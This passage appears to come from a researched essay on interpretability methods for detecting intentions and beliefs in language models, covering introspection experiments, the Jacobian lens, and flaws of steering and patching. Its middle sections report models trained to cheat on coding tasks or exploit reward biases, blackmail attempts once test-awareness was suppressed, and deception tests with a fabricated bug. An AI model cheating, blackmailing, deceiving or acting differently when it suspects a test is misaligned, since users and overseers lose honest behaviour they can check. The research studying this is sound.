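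If the model had judged the reply only by rereading the sentence and checking whether "bread" was a likely answer, changing its earlier activations while leaving the sentence readable should have made no difference. It did make a difference, so the model's verdict about what it meant depends partly on a state that existed before it produced the word. The match in content also matters, which makes this a small success on the *content test*.

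However, the state caused only the later answer about whether the word "bread" was intended, not the word itself, which the experimenter typed. One function of intentions is to keep track of whether one has done what one meant to do, but producing the action is a different function.

It is also unclear whether the state is an intention or an expectation. Lindsey suggests that attention heads may compare the word with what the model had predicted at that point. During the model's own turn, its prediction is also what it is going to say, so no experiment confined to that turn can separate the two. An experiment could separate them by adding "bread" before the user says "bread". If this makes the model more confident that the user meant it, the model is using its expectations, and the *agent test* would count against calling the state the Assistant's intention.

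### The dispute over introspection

Most of the controversy about Lindsey's paper concerns a different experiment, in which he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials each without an injection, the production models never reported one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply.

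One objection is that an injection might push a model towards "yes" regardless of the question. The lack of false alarms doesn't answer this, because those trials had no injection. A better control is to inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose right answer is "no". Lindsey did this and found no increase in affirmative answers. *introspection or entropy* applies a similar test to open models and concludes that they don't meet Lindsey's standards for introspection. One of these requires the state to influence the report internally, and another requires the model to represent that it is in that state, not just be affected by it.

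A second difficulty is that a model may detect that something is wrong without identifying what. Lindsey found that random vectors of a larger size also led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, and that the words it named followed no pattern. A detector of unusual activity would be enough to produce these reports. Naming the concept may be a separate and unsurprising step, since steering a model towards a concept generally makes it talk about that concept.

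*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports both steps in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, though they were mostly hidden. The model denied in its answers that anything had been injected, while its internal activations showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving it accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The information its answers carried about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, about a third of the log₂ 9 (roughly 3.2) bits needed to identify nine equally common concepts perfectly. According to *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague or poetic prompts about resonance and echoes produced similar shifts, so the information didn't have to be accurate, though it is hard to say what the model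 learned from those prompts.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed reply to the critics, examining how the model does the detecting. It reports that detection works across varied prompts without false alarms, and that no single direction pushing the model towards "yes" can explain it. The detection depends on computation spread over many feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers. Some features there carry evidence that something is unusual, and others control whether the model reports it. The ability is strongest when the model speaks as a trained assistant, so it seems to come mainly from post-training. These findings answer the objection about "yes" well, but the mechanism could still be detecting anomalies in general.

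In December 2026, after repeating the main experiments on a wide range of models, Shiller reviewed a year of this work in *LLM Introspection*. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Some models are also trained to deny having mental states, which makes the results harder to interpret. The most promising candidates are closed models that outsiders can't examine, so Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies have to show that their models really are different.

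The review's doubts about detecting injected concepts apply only partly to the prefill experiment. Nobody asks the model about injections there, and if a general disturbance or a bias towards agreeing explained the result, injecting an unrelated word should have had the same effect. The experiment is also more relevant to C2, which doesn't require that a model can report its states.

### Words a model is ready to say

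In July 2026, Anthropic published a method for finding out what a model is ready to say at some later point, whether or not it ever does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*. Imagine nudging the activation at one layer and one token, and measuring how the final layer changes at that token and every later one. For small nudges the relationship is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

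J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. To read an activation h, they apply the average matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities, which rank the words. Because of the averaging, the highly ranked words are those the activation would tend to make the model produce across all kinds of contexts, whether immediately or later in the text.

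Each word in the vocabulary also gets its own direction at each layer, so the researchers can exchange one word for another. They measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest alone. If an activation contains 5 units of "fight" and 1 of "light" (invented numbers), then

h' = h − 4·v_fight + 4·v_light

That swap comes from a couplet. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The soldier marched into the night", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model ended the line with "the coming fight". After the swap it wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed along with the rhyme. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, in a much larger model than theirs. But "morning light" is a common phrase, and the vector for "light" might promote "morning" by association, without any reasoning about how to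 reach the end of the line. Freezing the other features, as Hanna and Ameisen did, would help distinguish planning from association.

The same method works for intermediate steps that aren't plans. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, and the lens shows "spider" although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the right new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the first swap worked because the vector for "ant" already contained some "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

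In the experiment most like a decision, the model chose between A and B. The prompt gave a history of choices ending in A, stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" vectors reversed the choice in both cases. This is better evidence about content than the couplet is, because a plan to switch is different from a push towards the letter B. The evidence would be stronger still if the same "switch" vector produced A after a history ending in B.

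These vectors don't simply make their words likelier everywhere. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message and later asked the model about injected thoughts, it didn't mention lightning until the point in its reply where the question called for a name. When they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly", but this didn't disrupt the copying.

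### What goes through the workspace

The researchers compare this part of the model to the *global workspace* in a theory of how the human brain makes some information consciously accessible. In that theory, many specialised processes work separately, and information becomes accessible when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. The activations that a few lens vectors can build, which the researchers call the *J-space*, never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations beyond what random directions would, but they have a large share of the causal effect in reasoning. The researchers used a separate method to find a direction for an unspoken concept, then split it into the part inside the J-space and a larger remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell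 to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from influencing the J-space.

Much ordinary writing doesn't depend on the J-space. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do so. This is a problem for testing C2 with the lens alone, because C2 began as a claim about how models continue text. A representation of the writer could shape every sentence without entering the J-space, and a swap there would not reveal its effect.

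The J-space contributes to how a model writes about inner life. Researchers removed its strongest contents from a band of layers and asked the model to describe the experience of someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. The result was still detailed but read more like a log of events. Stories also lost experiential language, though their graded quality fell only slightly. Because the researchers removed ten concepts at a time, we can't tell from this which agent state was responsible.

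The lens also found suspicious words in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When a user asked it for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on, the lens found "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" at the start of its reply. These words were common across 40 ordinary coding prompts and almost absent in a version of the model without this training. They appeared even when the model had been trained only on synthetic documents describing such cheats and had not yet practised any. In a second model, trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored it, the lens found "reward" and "bias" even when a user asked it to multiply 17 by 23.

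In the multiplication example, at least, these words look more like a standing association left by training than the models' secret intentions. A plan to deceive should be about some deception, and there was nothing to deceive anyone about in the multiplication. The researchers read the words in these two models but didn't report removing them to see whether the cheating stopped.

In another case they did test for an effect. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in 180 runs of the scenario with the executive's affair, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When they removed the vectors for a set of such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the paper publicly cautioned that removing the vectors may mainly have stopped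 the model from *writing* that the scenario was a test, which would itself affect what it did next. The reviewer still expected some real effect, because the original model hadn't blackmailed anyone even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

The review is favourable overall. The reviewer considers the experiments on unspoken intermediate steps, including the couplet and the choice between A and B, strong evidence that models have a working memory. The review also describes a successful replication of several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, though in that model swapping the answer was sometimes about as effective as swapping the intermediate step. The reviewer regards the lens as a rough approximation to this memory. It can only identify concepts with single-token names, and errors in a vector do more damage when researchers use it to change a model than when they only read it. The reviewer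 therefore considers the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

### Training an answer to a question nobody asks

If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it *would* say should change what it does, even if it never says it. Anthropic's researchers tested this with *counterfactual reflection training*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks, stopped it partway through each one, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They showed the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it answer by applying them to the task. They then removed the principles and trained the model on the answers alone, without any examples of better behaviour on the tasks themselves.

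During testing, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model took the role of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted one, and now had to report its progress. In the other, its instructions contained a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn larger fees. A grader scored each reply from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive). After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens before the model replied. The researchers then removed the vectors for these words from both versions of the model.

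| Average deception score | Fabricated bug | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original model, vectors removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained model | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model, vectors removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

For the fabricated bug, removing the vectors undid 0.15 of the 0.18 improvement and had no effect on the original model. This result is strong because it links the change in behaviour to particular contents that training had added. For the hidden aim, removing the vectors undid 0.18 of the 0.33 improvement but also made the original model worse by 0.10, so perhaps less than a quarter of the improvement depended specifically on what training had added.

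Even the first column has a simpler explanation. To score well, the model had to admit to the fabrication, and words like "honestly" and "truth" are useful for admitting things. A model that can't easily use those words might be less forthcoming even if it is no less inclined to be honest. A test that measures honesty by an action, such as deleting the planted bug, would avoid this problem. The reviewer admired the technique but thought it added little support for the workspace account in particular, since other theories of how models think could have suggested the same experiment.

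### Likelier words or a commitment

For Bratman, an intention requires commitment, and a strong leaning towards some outcome isn't enough. The evidence for commitment in models is much weaker than the evidence that they represent words in advance.

Before Sonnet 4.5 replied in the blackmail scenario, for example, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". The model then declined to blackmail anyone, so these words didn't represent a settled plan. A word in the lens can be an option under consideration or an intention. Similarly, "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at Haiku's line break. This is no sign that the model is incapable of planning, since people also think of options and reject them when choosing what to do.

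Language models can commit decisively to one interpretation of an input. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote a commentary on Anthropic's paper, helped develop a version of the workspace theory in which information enters the workspace by *ignition*, a sudden jump to one interpretation. To look for something similar, Anthropic's researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. This commitment to an interpretation lasts for the rest of one pass through the layers, whereas an intention has to last while the agent acts on it.

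An agent with an intention should also notice when things go wrong and do something about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes close to testing this. The researchers found out which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap, and then began its reply with the other one. Right after this, the lens showed "BUT" much more strongly than it did after an inserted factual error. Yet the model went on to argue for the option it hadn't preferred in 88% of cases. It can change course, since after factual errors it corrected them or ended its turn nearly every time. Its preferences may have been too weak to defend. Together with Lindsey's experiment, the result suggests that Claude models can register that a word isn't the one they would have chosen, and will say so if asked, but don't reliably return to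 their original choice.

Plans also serve other plans. A poet chooses "rabbit" in order to rhyme with "grab it", and would switch to "habit" if the line went badly. Haiku made the same switch when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", which looks like pursuing the same aim by another means. But when they injected "green", the model wrote a line that led to "green" and didn't rhyme. The injected word shaped the whole line, as an intention would, but defeated the purpose for which a poet would have formed that intention. The injection may have been too strong for any aim to rhyme to overcome, so a fairer experiment would use the weakest injection that changes the ending and let the model write a few more words. A model that aims to rhyme should then continue past "green" until it reaches something that rhymes with "grab it". If the injection has only made "green" more likely, there is no reason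 to expect the model to do this.

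## What the intervention methods can get wrong

When researchers inject "green" into a model's activations and the model writes a line ending in "green", they learn how the model behaves in a state they created. To learn how it behaves without intervention, they have to assume that the altered activations work as natural ones would. Several papers test this assumption directly. Most study grammar, arithmetic or people's names rather than mental states, because the right answers are easier to establish, but researchers use the same methods on beliefs and emotions.

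### One vector, four effects

Researchers usually name a steering vector after its effect, so they call a vector that makes text sad a sadness vector. The name implies that adding more of the vector makes the text sadder, and that adding a second vector produces both effects together. Hewitt (2026) tested both expectations on common language models in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. One vector steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and one of those tasks was writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

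A vector's effect can change with its strength because many units in a feed-forward block do almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vector drives two such units. One switches on at strength 1 and promotes gloomy words. The other switches on at strength 3, cancels the first and promotes French. An experimenter would call this a gloom vector after trying only strength 2, but a French vector after trying only strength 4. Two vectors together can also push a unit past a threshold that neither reaches alone.

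So an effect at one strength doesn't establish what a vector represents, or even what it does at other strengths. This matters most for results that depend on high strength, such as the changes in Claude's preferences when the vector was half as long as a typical activation. It also complicates the *combination test*. If a belief vector and a desire vector together produce something that neither produces alone, the model may have combined a belief with a desire, but Hewitt's sums show that unrelated vectors can interact too, so the experimenter has to predict which interaction should appear.

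Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until they had the desired effects. An optimiser with thousands of numbers to adjust can find coincidences that an average over real texts would be very unlikely to produce. The emotion and persona vectors are such averages, so Hewitt's result doesn't show that they change meaning with strength. Hewitt rejects the distinction, arguing that averages of activations are odd objects too, that optimised vectors steer better with less damage, and that anyone who considers averages more natural should define "natural". That demand is fair, but the distinction still matters for evidence, because a vector's effect is more surprising, and so more informative, if nobody selected the vector for having it.

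Averaged vectors often fail on individual prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors are not a universal solution for controlling behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun made difference-of-means vectors for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, added them to Llama 2-7B-Chat, and counted the questions on which steering moved the answer in the wrong direction.

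A vector tended to be more reliable when the difference within each pair of training examples pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector, and when the vector separated the two groups of examples well. If half of the pairs differ along one axis and half along another at right angles to it, the average lies at 45 degrees to both and matches neither. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

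Braun also made vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Two vectors with the same effect can therefore be different representations, and we can't infer from the effect alone which one, if either, the model uses. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the matching concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder may partly explain this result, since its features are only a hypothesis about what the model represents.

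### A patch through a dormant pathway

Patching seems safer than steering because the new value comes from a real text. But researchers often patch only one direction in an activation, leaving the rest alone:

h' = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

Here v has length 1, h is the destination's activation and h_source is the source's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a part of the model that normally does nothing.

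A toy version of Ana's story needs only two numbers. The first is −1 when Ana believes the letter is in the desk and 1 when she believes it is in the shed, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 in both stories, and later layers add three times its value to the difference logit("shed") − logit("desk"). The destination is therefore (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), and neither affects the answer.

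Now we patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 for the source and −1/√2 for the destination, a difference of √2. Multiplying this by v gives (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1), and the logit difference rises by 3. The model now predicts that Ana will go to the shed, as if the patch had changed her belief. But patching the first number alone does nothing, since no later layer uses it, and patching the second alone does nothing, since it is the same in both stories. The diagonal patch changes the answer because it uses the difference in the first number, which tracks the belief, to change the second number, which affects the answer, although the model itself never connects the two.

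Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". It does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the output that a hypothesis predicts. They applied it to the residual stream and to a feed-forward block that earlier work had found to contribute little. The block computes 3,072 numbers but passes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions available to DAS in the block have no effect on the residual stream.

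The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | In the feed-forward block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

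In the residual stream, the direction kept most of its effect without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation also worked. In the feed-forward block, the effect depended mostly on a part that can't influence the output by itself, as in the toy example.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Reporting the percentage of the preference that a patch removes can also exaggerate its effect, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of a very small preference. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component that reliably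 supplies half of the shift is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Their argument seems right for GPT-2 on this task, where the average preference was far from negligible.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine pathway. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, an input x gives the hidden activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, so the third number carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues patched from an input of 5 into an input of 1, using only the part of the third number's direction that affects the output, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5. It fell short because they left the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the vector moves the output to 5. The illusory direction then passes the test too, because only one direction can affect a single output, so a network this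 small can't show whether the test rejects genuine pathways.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. They argue that a direction fitted to a single pair is bound to overfit. They would call the whole phenomenon a discovery about how networks distribute information rather than an illusion. The two sides' views were fairly close in the end, since Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

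For C2, the name matters less than whether the model connects the two numbers when nobody intervenes. A simple check is to patch the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the toy story, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and an effect of −3, which cancels the earlier effect of 3.

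Surprisingly often, a learned direction changes a model's answer more than replacing the entire input does. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that DAS learned at a point just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the input did. Most of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the learned effect fell close to that target across fourteen models.

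This problem is most likely to affect results that rely on a learned part of an activation, such as Steele and colleagues' value slot and router. Comparing the router with a random component doesn't rule out the problem, because nobody optimised the random component. The patch that made Llama answer "beer" copied a whole activation, so it can't have linked two unrelated directions within that activation.

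### Fitting an algorithm to any network

To claim that a model follows some algorithm, researchers need a way to translate between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. In DAS, this translation, called an *alignment map*, is a rotation of the activation that gives each variable its own directions. Finding variables that a model stores in a more complicated way may require a more flexible map. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on flexibility, some map fits almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

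The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The first means that an activation retains all the information in the input. A powerful enough map can therefore recover both inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer, leaving the network to do none of the algorithm's computation itself.

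The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, but Sutter and colleagues did learn some. They used the same two-name task as Makelov and colleagues, and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible map, untrained language models with random weights matched the algorithm's answers after every swap. The flexible map also fitted the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. A linear map fitted almost perfectly only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

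One response is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that models store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that at the time nobody had found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. This makes the assumption look reasonable, but Hewitt's results make it less certain.

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a normal English model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but that the rest of the model doesn't use. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map that combines the two will make it seem that the model writes "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman", which it never does. Unlike in Makelov and colleagues'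 example, the model regularly uses the direction that controls the output, but for a different purpose. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS with linear maps found such "parasite features" in real models.

Almost any property of a character will be decodable somewhere in a model, and almost any answer will have a direction that promotes it. A search that is allowed to combine the two could find a "belief" that controls where Ana goes, even in a model that never uses her belief. High accuracy after swaps is necessary to claim that the model represents her belief, but Sutter and colleagues' results show that it isn't sufficient.

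### Activations that no text produces

Even an intervention without any optimisation can put a model into a state it would never reach by reading. If the activations for some kind of text filled a circle of radius 1, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) would give (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although both numbers came from real texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that something like this will eventually happen for almost any shape if the experimenter swaps enough coordinates. It also reports measurements in language models showing that difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoders and DAS all moved activations away from their natural distribution. It mentions that some experiments have multiplied features by up to 15.

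This can be harmless, since a change that later layers ignore has no effect, but it can also be misleading. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit that assigns inputs to class A if any of three units is active. Adding the average difference between A and B to an example of B made the circuit classify it as an A, but in one of the two cases it did so by activating a unit that is silent for every real example of either class. The altered state could also have effects that appear only later. In an extended version of the circuit, the patched example was still classified as an A in some contexts, but in others the circuit assigned it to a third class that those contexts would not normally produce.

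Experiments on beliefs are unavoidably somewhat unnatural. When a patch makes the model represent Ana as believing that the letter is in the shed, the story still has her leaving it in the desk, and no ordinary text produces that combination of words and activations. The important question is whether the model processes this combination with the mechanisms it normally uses.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then turned the pathways off to find which of over a million interventions had depended on them. The models' tasks were to choose between "he" and "she" and between a singular and a plural verb.

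An obvious way to catch the bad cases is to measure how far an altered activation lies from the nearest natural one. On the pronoun task this was worse than guessing. Given one success that depended on a planted pathway and one that didn't, the distance was larger for the dependent one only 21% to 46% of the time. Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens afterwards. It reruns the altered model while forcing each later unit to stay within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then calculates

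score = (margin after the intervention − margin with later units restricted) / typical natural margin

where the margin is the logit difference in favour of the chosen answer. A high score means that the answer depended on units behaving abnormally. When planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, this test ranked the dependent success higher 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. That problem remains open.

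Training the intervention made the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, under 1% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of DAS's successes on verbs depended on such units when Liu and Chen barred it from the directions most likely to contain the real signal. These figures suggest that simple patches are usually sound and that learned ones need checking, though the test can miss unusual combinations.

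Grant and colleagues try to keep the altered activations realistic. If a patch should produce an activation that represents Ana as believing "shed" and leaves everything else unchanged, they average natural activations with those properties and penalise DAS for producing activations far from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions trained with the penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and Liu and Chen's results on distance are a reason not to treat a realistic-looking activation as proof of a natural mechanism.

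### When removing something changes nothing

The faults described so far can make an unused state look important, but ablation can hide the importance of a state the model does use. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a component of a language model, later components that were normally inactive could take over its function, which they called the hydra effect. Makelov and colleagues cite this as a source of false negatives.

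Suppose one attention head contributes 3 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. An experimenter removes it, and a backup head that had contributed nothing now contributes 2.5. The measured loss is only 0.5, so the removed head looks almost irrelevant even though it had contributed 3. Holding later components at their original values would reveal the full loss, because the backup could no longer respond. Removing both heads would also reveal it, but the experimenter would need to know about the backup.

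A state can also be spread over components that each look unimportant. Wu and colleagues used DAS to search GPT-2 for information about the order of the two names. A direction in the combined output of one layer's attention heads controlled the answer in about 48% of cases. When they tested each head in that layer separately, the figure was 0% for every head. An experimenter who tested only single heads would have concluded that the layer didn't carry the information.

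Both problems weaken the null results on agent states. Jamaa and colleagues found that disabling the units that responded most to false beliefs did no special harm, but other units might have compensated, or the information might have been spread more widely. The same caution applies when steering fails to change a model's moves in a maze. A null result shows that a particular intervention, at a particular place, didn't change a particular output. Concluding that the model doesn't use the state requires further evidence.

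### Controls

The most common control, a random vector of the same length as the real one, helps rule out that the text changed only because an intervention of that size disrupts the model. It's a weak control for a learned direction, because the search may have found a direction that works by coincidence, which a random vector wouldn't reveal. It's better to run the same search for something the model certainly doesn't do, such as choosing "is" or "are" by the subject's gender, or to run it on a model with random weights. If the search succeeds there too, its success with beliefs means little.

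Adding only small multiples of a vector helps with Hewitt's problem and with unnatural activations. An experimenter can first measure how far ordinary texts move the activation along the vector, then test several strengths within that range. Braun, for example, used seven multiples of each vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. If the effect appears only well beyond the natural range, or changes in kind as the strength increases, the vector's name describes what the vector does at one strength rather than the representation itself.

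Neither of these checks can show that a state is about a mind. That takes matched non-mental prompts, like the outdated photograph.

Testing predictions about new outputs is the best protection against finding a direction that simply produces the trained answer. Suppose an experimenter trains a direction on questions about where Ana will look, using only the desk and the shed. She should then run the rest of the *content test* without retraining, for example by checking whether the model writes that Ana takes the shed key. There is no reason to expect that result from a direction that only links a decodable belief to the word "shed". Wu and colleagues likewise insist on training with many examples and testing on different ones.

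The *natural-use test* requires removing a state as well as adding to it, but removing a learned direction can also mislead. In the toy story, removing the diagonal from (−1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which adds 1.5 in favour of "shed", so the model seems to have depended on a direction that it never used. Removing either number alone changes nothing, which reveals the mistake. The experimenter should therefore also remove the parts of a learned direction one at a time, and compare the direction's effect with that of patching the whole activation.

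Finally, a null result needs a positive control, which applies the same intervention at the same place in the same model to something known to affect the output. For example, if steering with a belief vector doesn't change a model's move in a maze, the experimenter could try a vector made from explicit instructions such as "go left". If that also fails, the method is too weak to show anything about beliefs. If it works, the null result for beliefs is informative, though a backup elsewhere in the model could still be masking the effect.
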